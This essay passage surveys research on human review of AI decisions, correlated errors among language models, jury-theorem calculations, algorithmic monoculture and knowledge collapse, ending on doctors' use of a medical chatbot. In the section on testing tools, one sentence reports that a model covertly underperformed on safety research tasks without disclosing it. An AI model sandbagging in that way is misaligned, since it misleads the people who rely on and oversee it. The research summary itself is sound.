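Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who behaves like the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments follows 73% of the wrong answers, or about 37. She corrects about ten and replaces the other three or four with different wrong answers.

She will also override some of the 950 right answers. In the first experiment, people rejected 7.3% of the right answers they received, and the rate was higher in the other two. At 7.3%, she changes about 69 right answers to wrong ones. After her review, about 109 cases are wrong, more than twice as many as if nobody had reviewed them.

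The general formula is:

**Errors after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w]**

Suppose an AI handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, called the catch rate, and wrongly overrides a share w of the AI's right answers. After review, N × e × (1 − c) of the AI's errors remain, and the reviewer has added N × (1 − e) × w new ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w.

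The table applies the formula to the same reviewer, with c at 19.7% and w at 7.3%.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 69 | 109 |
| 200 | 39 | 58 | 219 |
| 500 | 99 | 37 | 438 |

This reviewer improves the results only if the AI is wrong in more than about 27% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, her review helps only if she spoils fewer than about one in a hundred of its right answers. Human review can therefore go from helpful to harmful as an AI gets more accurate, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

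These numbers shouldn't be used to predict how real reviewers will perform. Someone who knows that an AI is rarely wrong will probably override it less, which would spoil fewer right answers but might also lower the catch rate. A reviewer who doubts the AI can also seek a second opinion instead of giving a final answer, in which case a mistaken override only causes a delay. The formula also counts all errors equally. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, this review would still be worthwhile if the benefit of correcting one AI error were more than seven times the harm of spoiling one right answer. The section on medicine reports how physicians perform in similar trials, and a later section covers ways to raise the catch rate.

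### From puzzles to real work

Unlike real work, these experiments used short puzzles, and participants had at most a few cents and a lottery ticket at stake. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments of this kind, and 20 of them tested novices. Professionals know their subject and can lose their jobs over a mistake, so they may check more carefully.

The planted errors were also far more frequent than those of a good AI doing routine work. Frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious, so catch rates could be lower in real use. People can follow wrong advice at high rates when errors are rare. Students in Skitka's flight simulator followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, which it gave on only six of 100 events.

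LLMs also make reliance harder to define. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that LLM output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a lawyer rewrites most of an AI's ten-page memo but keeps one invented case, a single accept-or-reject score can't describe what she did. Researchers would have to track each claim separately.

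Everyday users can also check an AI's answer, which participants in many experiments cannot do. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that users can search for a fact, ask again or request an explanation. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people still relied too much on AI when they could check facts. Some trusting participants never checked, and others asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described how they stopped evaluating the AI's output in their projects and then relied on it even more when they got stuck. Such accounts show that people do this outside the laboratory, but not how often.

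*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations. Its researchers came from three institutions, including Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. They used a Claude model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and in about one in 2,100 the user handed over value judgments to a severe degree. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. According to Anthropic's summary, users in such conversations typically asked for these judgments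 and accepted them with little pushback.

These low rates don't contradict the 73% from the puzzles, because the two studies measured different things. Sharma and colleagues didn't count deference as a harm in itself, and they had no answer key. If Claude had given a wrong drug dose and the Claude model rating the conversation had made the same error, the study would probably have missed it.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking answers against known correct ones. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential for harm. They did so less often than usual when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favorably.

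Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs that users were checking Claude's work in 9,830 conversations. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Polished work may discourage scrutiny, but users may also have checked it outside the conversation, by testing the code or showing the document to a colleague.

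An institution can measure how often its staff catch AI mistakes by planting errors in its own workflow and removing them before they do any harm. This tests staff on real tasks rather than the artificial ones used in experiments, and the institution knows where the errors are, which conversation logs don't show. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If staff catch ten of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If the institution plants errors in only one case in 20, so that staff don't become unusually alert, it needs 1,000 reviewed cases to get even that rough an estimate.

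## Testing whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

A doctor who doubts one chatbot's diagnosis can ask another company's chatbot. The second answer is a useful check only if the two systems tend to be wrong about different patients. Researchers can measure this using cases where the correct diagnosis is known.

### How the test works

Researchers can give two LLMs the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a known answer, and record their picks. Suppose each LLM gets 200 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the second LLM would miss about a fifth of the 200 questions the first missed, so both would be wrong on about 40. Suppose both are instead wrong on 100, two and a half times as many, and pick the same wrong option on 60 of those.

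Researchers summarize such results in several ways, and the same data give very different numbers.

| Measure | What it captures | Value in the example | Value for unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both err | How often two wrong answers are the same | 60% | 33% |
| Correlation of errors | How often both are wrong, compared with chance | 0.38 | 0 |
| CAPA | How often they give the same answer, right or wrong, compared with chance | 0.31 | 0 |

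The chance level for agreement when both err is one in three because each question has three wrong options. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and b is the share of questions that both get wrong, the correlation is:

**Correlation = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))**

In the example, that is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38.

CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Its formula is:

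**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

The two LLMs both got 700 questions right and chose the same wrong option on another 60, so they agreed on 760. Unrelated LLMs with the same accuracy would agree on about 653, which gives a CAPA of 0.31. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each LLM assigns to each option, so two nearly undecided LLMs don't count as complete opposites.

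A correlation between two LLMs' errors doesn't show whether they gave the same wrong answer. If one mistakes a torn aorta for a stroke and the other mistakes it for a migraine, a doctor who consults both sees that they disagree and may examine the patient again. Measuring how often the LLMs agree when both are wrong captures the more dangerous case, in which the doctor sees a false consensus, but it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

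### Results from more than 350 models

The largest test, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 LLMs and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 LLMs and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

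Some of this overlap has an obvious source. When two models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one was a version of the other with vision added. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues estimate that on HELM, when two models of average accuracy both answer a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about five points, and coming from the same company added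 seven.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

More accurate models can share fewer errors in total even when their errors are more strongly correlated. Two LLMs that are each 80% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.3, would both be wrong on 88 questions in 1,000. If both were 95% accurate and the correlation rose to 0.5, they would both be wrong on about 26. But when the first LLM was wrong, the chance that the second was also wrong would rise from 44% to about 53%. Users would therefore encounter fewer errors, but comparing the two LLMs' answers would reveal a smaller share of them.

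### Hard questions and faulty tests

Differences in question difficulty could explain the overlap in the two LLMs' errors. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 questions are easy and both LLMs always get them right, while the other 400 are hard and each LLM has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. On average, each LLM would get 800 right and both would be wrong on 100, as in the example, even though their errors on the hard questions are unrelated.

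Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both leaderboards. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checked whether errors still coincided more often than those estimates predicted. The correlations shrank sharply, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

However, that analysis measured a question's difficulty only by how many models missed it. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations almost disappeared, then reappeared as they added other companies' models. In the Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer rather than by what they were good at, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the similarity there is real. They couldn't determine whether this was also true for HELM.

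A better approach is to measure difficulty without using the models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had been answered by 100 people, and Kohli treated disagreement among them as a sign of difficulty. Nine LLMs from seven companies had an average error correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which removes any correlation not due to difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap, although different questions may be hard for LLMs.

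Faulty answer keys can also make models appear to share mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 LLMs on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model was marked wrong on. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, and some of that agreement reflected mistakes in the test.

Two chatbots can make the same mistake because the case is hard or because they learned the same misconception. The reason makes no difference to a doctor with one patient, but it matters to a hospital choosing a safeguard. A human colleague will probably also miss a case that is hard for everyone, but may well catch a misconception that only the chatbots share.

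### Do AI systems make the same forecasting errors?

Officials and investors often ask AI systems about future events. Researchers can measure the *signed error* of each forecast, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast has an error of +0.7 if the event doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does. The correlation between two systems' signed errors on the same questions shows whether they tend to miss in the same direction.

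In the first of three studies in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' signed errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation was 0.78 after removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise, and cites earlier research that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

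The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors overstates how much they share mistakes, because surprising outcomes also produce correlated errors. Two forecasters who answer 60% to every question have an error correlation of 1, since each outcome makes them wrong by the same amount. The Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the models, which ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. So roughly half of the models' squared error may have come from outcomes that well-informed people didn't foresee either. That would produce a correlation of about 0.5 even if the models' other errors were unrelated. The rest of the correlation suggests that the models do share mistakes, but some of those may come from missing the same news, because the prompt contained only the question and some background.

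The second study tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro compared the community's forecasts before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with its forecasts from February 2023 onward, using 179 questions that were open at the launch. The forecasts moved slightly toward the LLMs' later answers (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved toward the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the LLMs.

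This result is weak evidence that people resisted. If the true effect were as large as the study's estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro calculates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. The "after" forecasts could also come from as little as two months after the launch, long before the tested models existed. And Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

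In the third study, Spiro compared the topics on which people and LLMs were biased. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, for example, both people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. Afterward the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro infers that LLMs inherited human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but five topics are very few, the later period had only 60 questions, and chance could easily have produced the change. The early match could also reflect unexpected outcomes, since people and models would look equally optimistic if a run of technologies arrived later than expected.

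Zhang's (2026) study of stock picks, *Unanimously Bullish*, shows how misleading these correlations can be. Zhang collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026 and reports an error correlation of 0.96. But when all three rated the same stock, they all said "Buy" about 96% of the time, so they were right or wrong together depending on whether the stock rose. Zhang's own picks were "Buy" 830 times out of 833 and would have matched the models' errors about as well.

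### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and most of the leaderboard models are at least as old. Tests on newer models still show substantial overlap in their mistakes.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder test. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company (0.46 against 0.53 on the mix, and 0.38 against 0.40 on the harder test).

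Chen then gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), about twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Comparing systems two at a time can therefore understate how often every available system fails at once. But 17 is a small number, and a few errors in the answer key would change it considerably.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' forecasts on 113 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4's differed more. Similar forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, but the differences were useful. In the best team of five forecasts, leaving out Grok 4 reduced accuracy far more than leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own.

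In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report the most worrying result for anyone who asks one AI to check another. In September 2026, they had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. They compared these grades with those of two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted grade but write no text. For each decision model, they took its 84 most confident wrong grades and checked how the three LLMs had graded the same items.

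The LLMs gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts and the same as the Decider in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, about half of the verdicts would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies did only slightly better, at 94.8% and 79.8%. The LLMs hadn't seen the decision models' grades, so they weren't copying them. Some of these errors are debatable, because human graders had disagreed about most of the items that Jev got confidently wrong. Even so, a confident answer from one AI that a second AI agrees with is much weaker evidence than it appears.

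AI graders also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues found this for all nine graders they tested, even after accounting for the graded model's accuracy. One grader, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen series, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Meta model's, although the Meta model was more accurate.

### Uniformity or excessive variation

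AI systems can also cause harm by disagreeing. Two equally accurate systems might give opposite predictions about whether a defendant will return to court, so the defendant's freedom could depend on which product the court bought. Researchers call this *multiplicity*. Concern about it seems to conflict with the worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems.

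Gorecki and Hardt tested both worries in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They gave 50 LLMs six prediction tasks with four wordings of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes. The models' predictions were similar, but people rarely got an unfavorable prediction from every model. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the wording changed. The thousand doctors who asked one LLM about a torn aorta would therefore probably not all get the same answer, because they would describe their patients differently.

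In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random and 75% if they had all used the same LLM for the same job. The 20% isn't an error rate, because some of those applicants were probably unsuitable. Using different LLMs made the firms' decisions much less uniform, but applicants were still rejected by every firm far more often than they would have been by chance.

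AI systems may disagree about borderline applicants or patients and still give the same wrong answer about an unusual one. An average across all cases hides this difference, so it is worth looking separately at the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Why different systems err alike

Shared training text is probably the most important cause of shared mistakes. Rival companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so if most web pages say that a torn aorta causes severe chest pain, every model may learn to rule out a torn aorta in patients without that pain. Spiro's third study fits this explanation but can't confirm it.

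Developers also train their models on feedback about which answers people prefer. If raters at different companies reward the same confident, helpful style, the models may develop the same overconfidence. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as their accuracy rose, especially among models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with an effect of this later training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

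Developers' choices can add to the overlap in errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a basic design raised agreement on joint errors by about eight percentage points. Developers may also train a model on answers from another developer's model. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the Decider's training code used an OpenAI model to label some of its examples, and that model is a close relative of one of the LLMs that repeated the Decider's errors. Using a different design may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues saw little sign that models with an alternative to the standard design erred more independently.

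Nobody has yet separated these causes by experiment. That would require making a model less like the others without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

Buying from a second company helps less than one might expect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on estimation questions, the correlation between errors was 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same small model and 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Asking a different model is clearly better than asking the same one again, but errors were not measurably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

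*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how well 15 models judged whether statements were true. By one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%, and by another method it was slightly higher. Improving accuracy often reduces joint errors more than lowering the correlation does. If two systems are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint errors from 98 to 82 per 1,000. Lowering both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 68.

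### Testing the tools an institution uses

Exam results may not carry over to an institution's own work. A model can also do worse on one class of task without disclosing it, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). A law firm that wants to use one tool to check another should therefore test both on its own past questions. If each tool is wrong on one question in ten, 200 questions are enough for a rough answer. Both tools would be wrong on about two of the same questions if their errors were unrelated, and on about nine if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. The next section calculates how such a correlation affects a group's decisions.

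Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that works when nobody knows the right answers. The tester pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asks each system about the two separately. If two systems both accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false, and the tester doesn't need to know which. A law firm could ask each system in one session whether a claim is still within the filing deadline and in another whether the deadline has passed.

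The test finds only errors that lead systems to contradict themselves. Depending on the data, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses errors that two systems make consistently, for example when both favor the same mistaken reading of a statute.

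## Calculating what shared mistakes do to group decisions

Juries, medical boards and electorates pool many opinions partly so that the other members can outvote those who are mistaken. Shared mistakes weaken this protection, and simple probability can show by how much.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His theorem covers votes between two answers, one of them correct. If members err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

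Suppose 11 judges vote on a case and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

**P(majority right) = sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(11 − k) ≈ 98.8%**

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 11. A single judge gets 200 cases in 1,000 wrong, and the majority gets about 12 wrong.

Now suppose all 11 judges defer to one AI that is right 90% of the time. Each judge's errors fall from 200 to 100 per 1,000 cases. But the judges now all vote the same way, so the majority is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, and the court's errors rise from 12 to 100. The track-record argument supports each judge's decision to defer, but when all of them do, the court is about eight times as likely to be wrong.

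The damage depends on how many judges defer. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the judges' and only one or two judges defer, the majority is right about 99% of the time, as often as before. It is right 95.7% of the time when four defer and 92.6% when five do. Once six defer, they are a majority, so the AI decides every case.

The loss also requires that somebody pools the opinions. When a doctor treats a patient alone, no majority can outvote her, so the track-record argument still holds. The theorem matters for panels, second opinions and elections.

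### When human errors overlap too

Human judges don't err independently either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that push votes in the same direction, such as shared evidence, shared methods and even a hot, noisy room. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't remove these causes, so all 11 judges may still believe a convincing witness who lies.

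A beta-binomial model can represent shared errors. Cases differ in difficulty, so there are some that nearly every judge gets right and a few that most get wrong. Judges are still right 80% of the time on average, but the more difficulty varies between cases, the more correlated their errors are.

| Correlation between judges' errors | How often the majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
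| 0.1 | 93.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.3 | 86.4% |

At a correlation of about 0.19, the human majority is as accurate as the AI. At 0.2, the middle of the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, deferring to the AI no longer reduces accuracy. Adding judges would restore little of the majority's advantage, because even an unlimited number would be right only about 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, most judges are wrong, so adding more makes a wrong majority more certain.

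But the result depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose instead that in a random fifth of cases all 11 judges follow the same rumor, which is right 80% of the time, and in the other cases they err independently. Any two judges' errors again have a correlation of 0.2, but the majority is now right 95% of the time, so deferring to the AI would double the group's errors. An institution that knows only the average correlation between its staff's errors can't tell which situation it is in.

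Deference to a single AI is therefore most harmful to groups whose members have different evidence and training and currently correct one another. It does much less harm to a panel of similar people reading the same file, and may even help them if the AI is right about the cases that mislead most of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem in which the facts behind a vote sometimes mislead voters. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit, roughly how often those facts point toward the truth. If most voters take their facts from one AI, even an electorate of ten million can't be right more often than the AI is.

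### Counting effective advisers

The *effective number of advisers* is the number of fully independent advisers that would be as informative as a given group with correlated errors. For n equally accurate advisers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

**Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. Averaging reduces the variance less when the errors are correlated, and the formula gives the number of independent estimates that would reduce it by the same amount.

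Spiro's three LLM forecasters had an error correlation of 0.77, so they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent advisers. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise that number above 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3. Three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. Surprising events inflate both correlations, so the comparison is more informative than either number alone.

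The formula is only approximate for majority votes. Under it, the group of 11 judges with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to 3.7 independent judges, but in the beta-binomial model they do about as well as three. The formula also doesn't account for accuracy, and one excellent adviser can be worth more than five independent mediocre ones.

### The same average with a wider spread

The thousand doctors in the earlier example each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a torn aorta. If they err independently, the total number of errors will be between 81 and 119 about 19 times out of 20. If they all follow one system with a 10% chance of missing it, there will be either no errors or 1,000. The average is 100 in both cases, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rises from about 9 to 300. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the doctors' errors raises it to 134.

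If each error does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, this spread does not change the expected damage. Following the system also has a 90% chance of producing no errors. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. A health service that can treat 100 people for the effects of a wrong drug may not have the beds for 1,000.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

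In the calculations so far, the AI harms groups that pool their judgments. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can also harm competitors who make their decisions separately.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm. The recruiters at the two firms make independent mistakes, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total quality of the two people hired.

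The theorem has two main conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either list must be better on average than that list's second choice. The firm that picks second then does better by using a new, independent ranking than by taking the runner-up from its rival's list. Second, a firm must do better when the rival choosing before it ranks less accurately, because the rival is then more likely to pass over a good candidate.

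Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm exists that both firms will choose, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own recruiters. The rival's use of the algorithm has already made the firm worse off, because the rival hires the best candidates more often. When both firms use it, both therefore do worse than if they had kept their recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly better, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both still do worse than they would with their recruiters.

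The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, total quality was about 4% lower than with recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, everyone gains from sharing it. The conditions for harm also don't always hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking does no harm. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better using its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate independent one.

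Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms that each choose what is best for themselves get at least half of the best achievable total, regardless of the number of firms and sources of advice. The guarantee requires that candidates' values are never negative and that every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A systematic error can break the second requirement, for example if an algorithm always ranks people who took time off to raise children below weaker applicants. As violations become more extreme, the possible loss grows without limit.

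This theorem applies to AI advice only where people compete for the same things, as when two firms want to hire the same person. It doesn't apply to diagnosis, because two hospitals can both make the right one. Research funding is closer to the model. If every foundation uses the same LLM to rank proposals, a good idea that the LLM undervalues will rank too low at all of them.

### People whom every system fails

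Totals can also hide who bears the errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines *outcome homogenization* as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. If three lenders each reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three reject the same good applicant in 1 of 1,000 cases. If they use the same system, this happens in 100 of 1,000 cases, although each lender's error rate is still 10%.

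Bommasani found that training systems on the same data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and that this effect was larger for individuals than for demographic groups. Building systems on the same large general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), a follow-up study by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared nine commercial systems, three each for images, text and speech, using 11 datasets with 1.7 million data points. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same person more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one system improved, the improvement mainly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

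The study also compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models succeeded or failed together more often than chance would predict on darker skin, and slightly less often than chance on light skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. But two dermatologists are a very small sample, the models predate current LLMs, and some of the overlap may come from images that are hard for any system to read.

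### Could people stop producing the knowledge AI draws on?

The calculations so far treat people's own knowledge as fixed. Over years, deference could reduce how much independent knowledge people produce, leaving both them and the AI with less to learn from. Two models describe how this might happen.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who learn either from the full range of knowledge or from a cheaper AI that leaves out rare ideas. The model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve. The AI supplies samples only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the center, and public knowledge is a curve estimated from the 100 most recent samples. People are rewarded for moving public knowledge closer to the truth, and they learn from earlier rounds which source brings larger rewards. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the existing range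 of public knowledge is all there is.

After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when the AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. The damage was smaller when people learned quickly that rare knowledge had become valuable, and minimal when the AI covered two standard deviations. Without new generations, rare knowledge still shrank, but the loss didn't get worse over time. The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI leaves out and whether people notice, both of which Peterson assumed rather than measured.

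Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, focus on effort. A doctor needs general knowledge of medicine and specific knowledge of her patient, and each is worth more with the other. When she works through a hard case herself, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. An AI that tells her what is wrong with the patient removes most of her reason to make the effort, and the profession loses her contribution. The stock of general knowledge changes as follows:

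**1 / X′ = 1 / (X + λE) + Σ²**

X is the precision of general knowledge now, and X′ is its precision in the next period. E is total human effort, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Without effort, knowledge goes out of date and X falls toward zero.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than about 4%, a society can get stuck with no general knowledge, and it always will once AI passes a certain accuracy. If people respond less strongly, this can't happen, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, making AI more accurate eventually lowers welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent this by making AI advice less precise, and that better ways of sharing human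 knowledge always help.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured how people's effort responds to AI, which is crucial to the argument for collapse. They also think that making AI less accurate on purpose is politically infeasible. The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems, which could add to public knowledge. If they do so on a large scale, the argument for collapse fails.

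Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this for fields where a computer can check the results, such as formal mathematics. When they add AI-generated knowledge to the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level. The threat to general knowledge is therefore greater in fields such as law and public policy, where checking an answer is slow or impossible.

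In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the model for assuming that people within a generation are identical and that generations don't overlap. Experienced lawyers train new ones, and some people study a subject whatever the reward. Either could preserve knowledge longer than the model predicts, although senior staff can pass on only what they have learned themselves.

People's ability to recover from bad advice matters too. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which copying others is easy but leaves a population no better off, because fewer people check whether the copied information is still true. Adding an AI that learned from the population didn't remove the paradox, but letting people override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed did. People can only do this if they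 find out that the answer failed.

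## Checking AI advice in medicine

Doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was right from a biopsy, a scan or the patient's recovery. That should make medicine one of the easier professions in which to catch an AI's mistakes. But a very large share of the doctors who use AI already use the same product, so any mistake they miss can reach many patients.

### How many doctors use the same chatbot

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical journals and cites its sources. According to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, the company told NBC News in spring 2026 that about 650,000 US doctors, or 65%, actively used it, and that doctors had consulted it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April. The service is free, and advertising by drug and device companies pays for it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI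 chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).
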